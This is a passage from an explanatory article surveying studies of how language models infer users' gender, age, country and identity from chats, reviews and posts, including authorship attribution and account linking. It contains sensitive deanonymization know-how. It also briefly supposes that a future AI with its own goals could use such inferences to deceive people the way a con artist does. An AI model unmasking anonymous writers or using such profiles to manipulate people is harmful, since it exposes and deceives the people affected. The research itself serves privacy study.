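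Many of the other examples contain no dialect. One commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make some right turns from the left-hand lane. Another writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade, which reveals their approximate age however they phrase it.

### Dating profiles

A group of AI safety researchers ran a similar test in 2024 with labels that the writers had supplied themselves. They took essays of about 300 words from 2012 profiles on the dating site OkCupid and asked GPT-3.5 one short question at a time, such as whether the author was male or female. Most experiments used 300 profiles.

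They also recorded how much probability the model gave to each answer and calculated a Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The baseline uses only how common each group is:

| | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
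| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 93.0% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

GPT-3.5 was good at the first three. On age, it was right more often than the baseline but had a worse Brier score, which means it was overconfident. Adjusting its probabilities afterwards to match how often it was right improved that score to 0.31.

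The model guessed sexual orientation wrong for about 33% of the writers. At most 7% were gay or bisexual, so it would have done much better by answering "straight" every time. At least 26% of all the writers must have been straight people whom it mislabelled.

The essays come from people describing themselves to potential partners, which makes the task easier. The researchers removed profiles containing words that stated the writer's gender, but this lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%. They also worried that GPT-3.5 might have seen the profiles in training, so they tested it on newer student essays that it couldn't have seen. These were about assigned topics, and its accuracy on gender was 80%. Either the assigned topics or the lack of earlier exposure could explain the lower accuracy.

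These researchers were concerned about privacy, but they also feared that a future AI system with goals of its own could use such inferences to deceive people. A con artist has to avoid saying anything the victim won't believe, often for months, and so needs a good idea of what the victim believes and whom they trust. The researchers tested gender and age because they could find data with those labels. They considered beliefs and gullibility much more important, but the dating profiles offer no direct evidence about either.

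### The guess inside the model

A model may infer a writer's attributes without mentioning them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a finding that frontier models change their behavior based on who they infer the user is, but rarely acknowledge doing so. Researchers therefore also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these activations, such as the user's age group.

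Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama 2 to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To get conversations with known labels, they had language models play users with given attributes. The best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4, reading the conversations as a check, identified the intended age only 88% of the time. The probes may have done better partly by learning how a language model writes when it plays a teenager or a pensioner.

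The researchers then showed the readings to 19 people while they chatted. Average accuracy across the attributes rose from about 55% to about 80% as the conversations went on, though it was lower for women. The Berkman Klein Center's article about the project, *black box* (2025), shows that a few words can change a reading. "Hi, how are you?" can shift the age from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio can shift it to older adult.

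Chen and colleagues also altered the activations to make the user look richer or poorer to the model, a technique called steering. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. It also shortened an itinerary for the Maldives. So the activations the probes read, or others closely tied to them, can affect the answers.

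It is less clear whether the probes detect a model of the user. If someone mentions their Rolls-Royce, a probe could predict high status from activations that merely record the word. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, raised this doubt about their own project. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested it by using simple methods to predict the same labels from the text alone, and these did almost as well as the probes. The probes' high accuracies therefore can't show that Llama 2 had inferred anything about the user beyond what the words already revealed.

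One way around this problem is to train the probe on one kind of clue and test it on another. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) used 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users explicitly stated their gender, race or class. Probes trained on these statements also responded to indirect cues such as names and occupations. A probe that had only learned to spot the word "woman" couldn't do that, so the model must represent the statement and the cue similarly.

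Steering experiments test whether models use the demographic information they infer. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. The strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the models' recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the effect, often more successfully than telling the model to ignore demographics. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2, in which the model's estimate of the user's age usually adjusted within about one message after a different user took over the conversation.

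These experiments make it likely that models keep some internal estimate of who is writing. They don't show how much of that estimate comes from dialect or style, because most of the cues researchers insert are facts about the user.

### Newer models and harder tests

*SPARC* (2026) notes that Staab and colleagues kept the 520 Reddit profiles private because they contain sensitive information. Nobody outside the original team can therefore test a newer model on them. Later researchers have had to build their own tests, so comparing published scores won't show how much models have improved since GPT-4.

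A popular substitute for real posts is SynthPAI, a public set of more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments that language models wrote as 300 invented people. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) used it to show that someone who obtained part of the internal state of Qwen, a language model, could estimate a writer's age without seeing the comments. The estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. As with any test on synthetic comments, the errors may be larger for real writers.

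Other studies have returned to text by real people. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapted Staab and colleagues' instructions for newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected new Reddit data. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tested how well models infer age and sex from 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users. It took the labels from the short descriptions users display beside their names and filtered out direct self-disclosure. These choices fix two weaknesses of the 2023 study, because the labels come from the users and the model can't simply find the answer in a comment.

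The most sobering result comes from real conversations with chatbots. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, single conversations by people who had reported their own details. Kimi beat the majority-class baseline on only two of seven attributes:

| | Always guessing the most common label | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
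| English proficiency | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Gender | 49.8% | 58.6% |
| Marital status | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| Religion | 59.9% | 58.8% |
| Age | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Ethnicity | 73.2% | 68.4% |
| Education | 59.7% | 33.0% |

Kimi chose common labels such as "male" and "18-34" too often. *DAIQ* (2025) found a similar pattern in 18 models. Given questions with no demographic clues, the models often assigned the writer to a socially dominant group.

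Probes did poorly on the real conversations too. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, and the probes' best F1 scores were around 0.70, even when there were just two groups of equal size. Chen and colleagues' probes had been at least 94% accurate on conversations between language models.

Current models may be able to score higher than Kimi did here. The researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, asked about every attribute in a single request, and showed it one conversation at a time. They also scored it on everyone who gave an answer, whereas Staab and colleagues kept only cases that a person could solve. That difference in selection could easily affect the scores more than the difference between the models.

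### How much comes from wording

Most of the success in the Reddit study probably came from what people wrote about. Staab and colleagues rated how hard each of their original 1,184 labels was to find. For 311 of them (26%), the writer had stated the answer explicitly. Another 561 (47%) were nearly as easy, and the example in the guidelines is a writer who mentions that "my wife and I" are expecting a second child. The examples for the harder levels include mentions of a local park, an ice cream shop or a street corner. A model could solve nearly all of these without using the writer's style.

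When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete places, people, organizations, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from about 86% to 55%. Some of the remaining accuracy must come from wording like "leh", but some comes from facts that don't name a place, like the hook turn.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how far classifiers rely on content by training them to tell Bible translations apart. When each translation's training examples came from different passages, the classifiers partly learned the passages, and their accuracy fell when the passage no longer indicated the translation. Classifiers trained on the same passages in every translation did better because only the wording differed. The closest equivalent among the attribute tests is the set of student essays on assigned topics, where GPT-3.5 still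 guessed gender correctly 80% of the time. But two students can answer the same question with different arguments and examples, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

Kimi beat the baseline by the most on English proficiency, which was also the attribute that probes predicted best. Learners can make the same mistakes whatever they are asking about, such as leaving out "the", as many Slavic speakers do. Religion and marital status don't affect grammar this directly, so a model that tries to infer them from a conversation about a recipe may have to rely only on how common each answer is.

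## What a user's chat history gives away

Kimi processed one conversation at a time, but a company that keeps chat logs may have everything a person has typed over months or years. Zaman and Garimella gave a language model whole ChatGPT histories, except for the messages in which users described themselves. That makes their study the closest test so far of what ordinary chatbot users give away.

### Donating and redacting the histories

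The donors were workers on Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each donor used ChatGPT's export feature to download their full chat history, then uploaded it and filled in a short survey. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which draws on the same donations, reports 1,252 donors and 202,590 conversations, collected in February 2026. Zaman and Garimella ran their inference tests on data from 1,057 people: 456 from India, 206 from Nigeria, 205 from Brazil and 190 from Pakistan.

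Meta's Llama 3.3 found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages. A quarter of these messages were about jobs or education, almost a fifth about lifestyle and habits, 1.5% about age and 0.3% about gender. The median user had disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. The 34.5% is a generous count, because Llama was instructed to treat a question as being about the user unless the user clearly said otherwise. Someone who asked about a friend's rash without mentioning the friend would be counted as disclosing their own health information.

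For the inference test, the researchers used Llama to remove messages in which users identified themselves, such as "I am 25", "As a mother" or "As an Indian". They then asked the same model to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. The model gave two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer and could name any country in the world.

Zaman and Garimella used one model as both filter and guesser so that the guesser would recognize disclosures no better than the filter did. But the filter checked each message separately, while the guesser read them together. A question about an exam, a complaint about a landlord and a request for a recipe could each pass the filter but together point to one country.

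The filter's instructions covered age, gender, family roles, religion and background, but not where the user lived, so a price in rupees could stay in the text. The paper is also inconsistent about place names. Its methods section describes a program that detects names and places as a check on the filter, but its discussion treats that program as part of the redaction. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* describes software that replaced such names with generic tags when the histories arrived. If many place names remained, the results for country would be much less surprising.

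### How accurate the guesses were

The table gives weighted F1 scores for Llama and two baselines. XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, learned from other donors' labelled histories. Its features included words, word pairs, topics, sentiment, punctuation and sentence length.

| | Always guessing the most common label | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
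| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama beat XGBoost on all three without any training on the donors' data, though only narrowly on age. Deleting self-descriptions isn't enough to hide a user's country or, in many cases, their gender. These guesses don't reveal anyone's name, but other researchers have re-identified scientists from interviews with the names removed.

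The gender result looks more modest when measured by plain accuracy. Llama inferred gender correctly for 76% of users, and always answering "male" would have been right for about 66%. It chose the correct age group 52% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing 25 to 34.

Llama identified the correct country for 81% of users, which is lower than its F1 of 0.86 might suggest. It often mistook users for Americans, and this lowers the F1 less than confusing two of the four countries in the average, which don't include the United States. For example, calling a Nigerian user American lowers only Nigeria's recall, while calling the same user Indian also lowers India's precision.

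The baselines for country are also easy to beat, because most Brazilians write in Portuguese. If all the Brazilian donors did so and nobody else did, a program that labeled Portuguese writers "Brazil" and everyone else "India" would score about 0.50, almost as high as XGBoost. Llama must have used other clues to tell Nigerians, Indians and Pakistanis apart. Its "Nigeria" predictions were right 99% of the time, and it identified 75% of the Nigerians.

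### How much of a history the model needed

Zaman and Garimella made each guess 20 times, starting with the first 5% of a donor's messages and adding 5% each time. With only the first 5%, the guesses reached an F1 of 0.70 for country and 0.71 for gender, but only 0.41 for age. Donors sent about 1,000 messages each on average, so 5% is about 50 messages, though a few heavy users may have raised that average considerably.

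The researchers also recorded how much of a user's history Llama needed before its answer was correct and stayed correct. The median was 5% for country and gender, the smallest share they tested, and 70% for age. These medians exclude users for whom Llama never settled on the right answer. For gender, they also include cases where Llama's default answer happened to be right. A program that called everyone male would be right about every man from the first message without using the text. Llama needed an average of 21% of the history for the men it got right and 37% for the women.

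The 70% figure for age may be partly an accident. Llama's accuracy on age fell from 52% to 43% when it read 65% of the messages, then returned to 53% at 70%. A user whose age it got wrong at 65% couldn't count as settled before 70%, even if all its other guesses about that user were right.

With the whole chat history instead of only the first quarter, accuracy rose from 85% to 95% for Indians but fell from 94% to 81% for Brazilians. The fall is hard to explain if Portuguese is such a reliable sign that a user is Brazilian.

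### The model's reasons and its mistakes

To see how Llama reached its answers, Zaman and Garimella coded 600 of its explanations and found four recurring patterns:

| What the user wrote | What Llama took it to mean |
|---|---|
| Questions about Linux, cybersecurity, engineering or finance | A man |
| Evidence of advanced technical skill | Someone in the United States or Britain |
| Fluent English without local words or currency | Someone in the United States |
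| Questions about modern software or career tools, or brief, informal messages | A young person |

The mistakes largely fit these patterns. Llama correctly identified only half of the 360 women and labelled 165 of them as men, but it labelled only 56 of the 697 men as women. It also failed to identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over, including some who had asked about 3D modelling software. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Kimi similarly never placed anyone in the group aged 55 or over.

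Llama gave the wrong country, or no usable answer, for 47% of Pakistanis and 25% of Nigerians, about 140 people in total. It labelled only 113 people from all four countries as American or British, so Zaman and Garimella's discussion is wrong to describe all 140 as mistaken for Americans or Britons. Llama also wrongly labelled about 60 people as Indian, many of them probably Pakistani.

Some of these guesses were reasonable given the information Llama had. Of the people it labelled male, 79% were men. It wasn't given the list of four countries the donors came from, and the United States is a sensible guess for a fluent English speaker who gives no other clue. A company that could see a user's internet address would seldom get the country wrong, but the address wouldn't help it recognize that a user asking about Linux is a woman.

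The explanations are weaker evidence than the errors, because a model's explanation can differ from what produced its answer. A better test would be to replace the Linux questions in a woman's history with cooking questions and see whether the model's guess changed.

### Chat logs and search histories

For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of videos watched. They gave Llama each record separately and added four attributes. The table shows weighted F1:

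| | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Chat logs were best for inferring age, education and voting, and searches were best for the rest, though many of the gaps are small. Only 38 of the 212 people were women, and Llama correctly identified 20 of them from their chats and 23 from their Google searches. The gender scores are high mainly because most of the people were men; always answering "male" would score 0.74. Llama didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over from any of the four records.

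The gap for religion is larger and easier to explain. People search YouTube for prayers and rituals, and a query such as "namaz ka tarika" (how to perform the Muslim prayer) makes the user's religion fairly obvious. The score of 0.71 from chat logs is less impressive because about 80% of people in India are Hindu. In a group with the same religious mix as the country, always guessing "Hindu" would also score about 0.71.

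The viewing histories are the best test in this comparison of how much wording matters, because the users chose the videos but didn't write the titles. Llama still scored 0.86 on gender from these histories, compared with 0.88 from the chats. Users' interests can therefore reveal nearly as much about their gender as their conversations do.

### What the study can't show about wording

These scores can't isolate the effect of wording because the chats still included their topics, but two of the four patterns do involve wording. Llama took the absence of local words as a sign that a user was American, and brief or informal messages as a sign that a user was young. Both inferences led to mistakes. Writing in Portuguese is also a choice of wording, but recognizing a language is very different from detecting someone's region or class from their English.

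Researchers could isolate the effect of wording by having a model rewrite every message in plain standard English, keeping the content, and then repeating the test. If the scores hardly changed, the users' style must have mattered little.

The study has other limits, and its results could understate or overstate what today's models would infer. Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, was right about country 83% of the time in a preliminary check of four open models on 100 cases for each attribute, compared with 68% for a much smaller Llama, so today's larger models may well do better. They may also refuse to guess, as Kimi did for about 500 of 8,011 conversations.

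The donors were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. Zaman and Garimella suggest that this may have made them easier to profile. It could equally have made some of them harder, since Llama's typical mistakes involved technical women and Pakistanis who wrote fluent English.

### Other studies of real chats

Neplenbroek and colleagues concluded that models struggle to infer who a user is, but the two studies found similar results on gender. Kimi beat the majority-class baseline by about 9 percentage points after reading one conversation, and Llama beat it by about 10 after reading a whole history. The results differed more on age, where Kimi fell below the baseline and Llama beat it by 12 points. Most of the conversations Kimi read came from people whom researchers had told to discuss their values or something controversial, which probably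 produced fewer clues to daily life than months of ordinary use.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that the topics people chose varied by social group. For example, job searches were more common among younger and unmarried users, and travel was more common among women. Because these groups differ only in how often they raise a topic, one conversation about a holiday is only weak evidence of the user's gender. A history of hundreds of conversations gives a model many more such clues to combine.

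Race may be harder to infer from chats. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) placed real conversations by Black and White Americans before unrelated questions and measured how the models' answers changed. The changes were almost the same for both groups, with a correlation of about 0.99. Either the models did not detect a difference between the groups or the difference barely affected their answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that when Tonneau's team directly asked a small Llama model for the user's race, it mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated it.

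Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, tested personality rather than social group. They collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort people into three levels of each trait. The model did better than chance in several cases. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, it beat the baseline for extraversion by 44%, which would be an accuracy of about 48% if the baseline was one in three. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 61% at best and improved with longer histories. The users were from the United States and Britain, so at least the benefit of longer histories isn't confined to Zaman and Garimella's four countries.

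The closest thing to a test of wording in real chats is a small pilot in which Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026, *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*) collected requests for help with code from 15 male and 13 female programmers. Because all the requests were about code, the range of subjects was fairly narrow. The women used more personal pronouns and more hedges such as "can" and "could". Their most common two-word phrase was "can you", which appeared 1.38 times per 100 words.

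Janzen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to guess a user's gender from a single request. It scored a weighted F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.28 for always giving the most common answer in the training data and about 0.50 for tossing a coin. They also tested the classifier on 79 new requests from a second study, in which everyone had the same programming tasks. It was right about 62% of the time. Always answering "male" would have been right 58% of the time, or on about three fewer requests.

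The words that pointed most strongly to women included "thanks" and "please". "Hashtags" pointed to men, but one task was to repair a program that checks hashtags, so anyone might have typed the word.

Polite words are an ambiguous clue to a writer's social group. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana and Cercas Curry (2025) surveyed 1,000 people and collected 6,482 of their requests to language models. People of lower socioeconomic status wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often and used more concrete language. A model could take a "thank you" at the end of a message as a sign of the writer's gender, their class or neither, and many people in every group are polite.

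## Naming the writer from a single text

A model can sometimes identify a chatbot user by name, even though guesses about a user's gender or class are often wrong. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted the first 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who had written them. The passage was about two political television series, *The West Wing* and *Servant of the People*. Claude said the most likely author was Piper, as she recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

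Burrows's Delta requires writing samples from every candidate. Claude had no samples or list of candidates, only what it had retained from training. To keep her account from identifying her, Piper also turned off the memory feature and used incognito mode. She then got the same answer through Anthropic's programming interface, and a friend got it on his own computer.

A political column by Piper is easy to attribute, because she has published many and few people write them. But Claude also named her from a report on a student's progress, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The essay described competitive debating, which Piper admits may have been a clue. Claude needed much longer passages of unpublished fiction to name another columnist, Megan McArdle. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes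 her as saying that it took 1,441 words of a romance novel and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel.

Piper found many of the models' explanations nonsensical. Claude's explanation for her film review was that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement she has ties to, famously love the film. She doubts that they do. ChatGPT's explanation for the application essay was that it was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. Piper thinks the models detect small habits in the prose and make up their explanations afterwards.

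### Friends mistaken for one another

Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names, but it wrongly guessed other members of their social circle. One friend, who has no public social media accounts, let Piper test some of her messages from a Discord channel. Claude guessed two other people in the channel, one of them Piper. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends. It also mistook a second friend for another member of the circle.

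Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their subculture. On this view, Claude had placed the writer in the right group and then named a member it knew. That is plausible, but friends also discuss the same subjects, and Piper doesn't report how many guesses fell outside the group. If Claude suggests Piper and a few other prolific writers for almost any thoughtful message, we learn little about her friend's style when it names them. Testing Claude on messages by strangers would show how much more often it names those writers for her friends' messages.

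One reader suggested that Claude favors Piper because she is known for asking models to guess authors. Claude's training text may include her earlier tests, which would give her an unusually high base rate as the answer whenever someone asks the question. Piper's instructions may also have helped, since she told Claude in her published prompt for the film review that the passage was part of a series of tests. A tendency to guess Piper could explain why Claude named her for her friend's messages, but not why it named other friends.

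Another reader suspected that saved settings were affecting the answers. This reader at first got other names for Piper's text, mostly those of writers listed in the reader's account preferences. After deleting the list, the reader got Piper's name every time. Saved settings can spoil such a test, but they don't seem to explain Piper's result.

*Claude knows who you are* offers some evidence that a writer doesn't have to be famous to be recognized. Stevens, a little-known blogger, reports that Claude reliably produced the right name from a new passage about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject Stevens had hardly written about. The prompt helped by mentioning that the writer had published work online and that Claude had recognized them before, which rules out most people, but Stevens couldn't get the name from that introduction alone.

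Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* (truesight is a nickname for the ability to identify a writer from a text) shows how clues to several groups can together identify a writer. Claude identified Järviniemi from unpublished mathematics. It recognized the style of competition problems, and Järviniemi is among the first people it lists when asked about Finnish contestants. Claude also associates Järviniemi with a doctorate in number theory and with posting on LessWrong, a forum whose members share a recognizable way of writing. Very few people belong to all of these groups, even though each has many members.

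All these trials are weakened by the fact that people are more likely to publish a startling success than a failure. Results also vary between versions of the same model. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* got the right name from Opus 4.7, but the newer Opus 4.8 guessed only after four rounds of persuasion, and its first twenty names were wrong.

### Fifteen thousand anonymous reviews

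*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of each of 18,677 texts. Each model read one text at a time, with no web search, writing samples or list of candidates, and had to name the writer and state its confidence. The texts were either private or recent enough that the models were unlikely to have memorized who wrote them.

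The largest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), written by 3,342 researchers. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had helped run the conference, tested the models on the reviews with an ethics board's approval and didn't share the reviews with his co-authors.

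Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. This counts answers with an abbreviated first name or a missing middle name, and the figure is 50% without them. The table compares it with three other models:

| | Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
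| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Research papers on language technology | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |

For papers, naming any one of the authors counted as correct. On Reddit the model had to give the exact username.

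The journal reviews look hard to attribute partly because AI wrote many of them. A commercial detector labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and Fable named the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the rest. For 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, whose reviewers include prominent experts, Fable was right 78% of the time.

### Whom the models recognize

People who review for a major AI conference have usually published papers, so the ICML result comes from a group that models have had an unusually good chance to read about. The Reddit accounts varied much more. Desai and colleagues counted each account's posts and comments over a year in the forum where the test comment appeared:

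| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

These comments were at least 200 words long and came from 32 forums, most of them about science or programming, so the figures probably overstate the risk to someone who posts short, casual comments. Accuracy also varied widely by forum. Fable identified the writers of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programming, but only 13% in one for anthropology questions.

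Fiction followed the same pattern. Fable named the writer for only 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a book-review site, but for all 34 stories by people whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there.

AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of a person's writing a model was trained on. Desai and colleagues instead gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable identified the reviewer in none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and in 76% of those by people it rated 3.

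For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, this rating predicted which accounts the model could identify better than post count did. Given one account that Opus could identify and one that it couldn't, the rating put them in the right order 89% of the time, compared with 78% for post count. That makes sense if how well a model has memorized a person doesn't always match how much they post.

Another experiment suggests that the models have retained something like a profile of the people they can recognize. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the name of a forum. It then tried to identify the person from those imitations. It named the target at least once for 45% of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognized from real comments. It never named the target for accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had recognized. Someone could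 use the same ability to forge a comment that a model would attribute to an innocent person.

Fable also did better on longer stories. It named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, but each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may have had better-known writers.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a question before answering, also affects accuracy, and more of it seems to help most when the writer's account is only slightly familiar to the model. For these accounts, Fable's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, though the group had only 19 accounts, so the exact gain is uncertain. The setting made almost no difference for very familiar accounts, which Fable named about 90% of the time regardless. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy rose from 0% to 8%.

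### How much of the clue is wording

A model might name a paper's author simply by knowing who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers that the detector judged to be human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 progressively more of each paper and counted how often it named one of the authors:

| What Opus 5.5 read | Named an author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords for the topic | 12% |
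| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

The keyword results show that a broad topic is rarely enough to identify the writer. The rest of the increase may not come from wording, because an abstract also reveals the particular problem, method and results, which may be enough to point to one laboratory. The full text adds the authors' datasets, their arguments and the earlier papers they cite, sometimes including their own. The question also changed with the text provided. Opus had to name two researchers who work on the problem when it was given keywords or an abstract, and had to name the authors only when it was given the full text. The last increase in the table, from 53% to 76%, is a difference of eight papers.

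A second test used published journal reviews. Opus correctly named the reviewer 2.0% of the time when given the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% of the time when given the review itself. The review must therefore reveal a lot about its writer, but much of that could be opinions and expertise rather than wording. Some reviewers also cite their own papers, and Fable named 80% of those who did, compared with 17% of those who didn't.

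One correct answer involved a mix of self-disclosure, content and wording. The writer, a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability*, had disclosed their field: "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". The review's content included a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier. For wording, Fable cited British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. According to Fable's explanation, the specialist position left only a few candidates and the language eliminated most of them.

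Piper's experience is a reason not to take such explanations at face value. Desai and colleagues had another model check factual claims in the explanations for ICML reviews against web searches, and it judged 96% of the claims it could assess to be correct. But a true claim about a researcher may have played no part in the model's choice. Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the layout of the review. This hints that Fable relies heavily on content, at least when identifying scientists.

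The best evidence that wording matters is indirect. Having an AI reword the texts reduced accuracy but didn't eliminate it, so at least some of the signal was in the phrasing. Desai and colleagues didn't run a cleaner test, in which many well-known writers would express the same points in their own words.

### When a confident answer is right

A model that is right 31% of the time may still help someone unmask people if its stated confidence shows which answers to trust. Fable was right 27% of the time on the public texts, which exclude both collections of private reviews. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

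Fable is therefore badly underconfident. Someone who ignored every answer given with less than 25% confidence would still keep about four fifths of the correct names, because the ignored answers were right only about 7% of the time. Only 0.3% of all answers were wrong despite a confidence of at least 80%. Other models were less reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, reported an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time.

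The 87% depends on how many of the writers a model can recognize. About 3% of all the public texts received a wrong name with at least 25% confidence. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 anonymous complaints through Fable, and only ten come from people it would recognize. If it wrongly names the other writers at the same 3% rate, the employer will get about 30 wrong names and at most ten right ones, so at most about a quarter of the names will be correct. Fable may wrongly name unfamiliar writers less often than this assumes, but the employer would have no good way to know.

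### Linking accounts through facts

A writer whom no model has memorized can still be identified if they mention the same facts in two places. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) studies a method in which language models summarize what an account reveals, search for matching profiles, compare the likeliest ones and give no answer when confidence is low. The researchers distinguish this from stylometry because it uses what people say, not only how they say it.

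In one test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. At 99% precision, their system found 45.1% of the matches. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1%. The correct matches were known because these people had publicly linked their two accounts, and the researchers acknowledge that such people are probably easier to find than those who want to stay hidden.

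Another test shows that the approach depends little on style. The researchers split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles, one from a large general forum and one from smaller specialist forums, and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the matches when the profiles had one film in common and 48.1% when they had ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the approach on people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about how they used AI and released partly redacted transcripts. Lermen's team gave a system with web access the 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the names correct, a precision of 82% and a recall of 27%. The team had to check the matches by hand, so these figures are less certain than those from tests with known answers.

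Most of the matching tests guaranteed that the right person was in the pool, which is rarely true in practice. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their data don't support this estimate. The system could wrongly match only about one in a million accounts without a match, and they tested it on about 5,000, which is too few to establish an error rate that low.

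### Who is exposed

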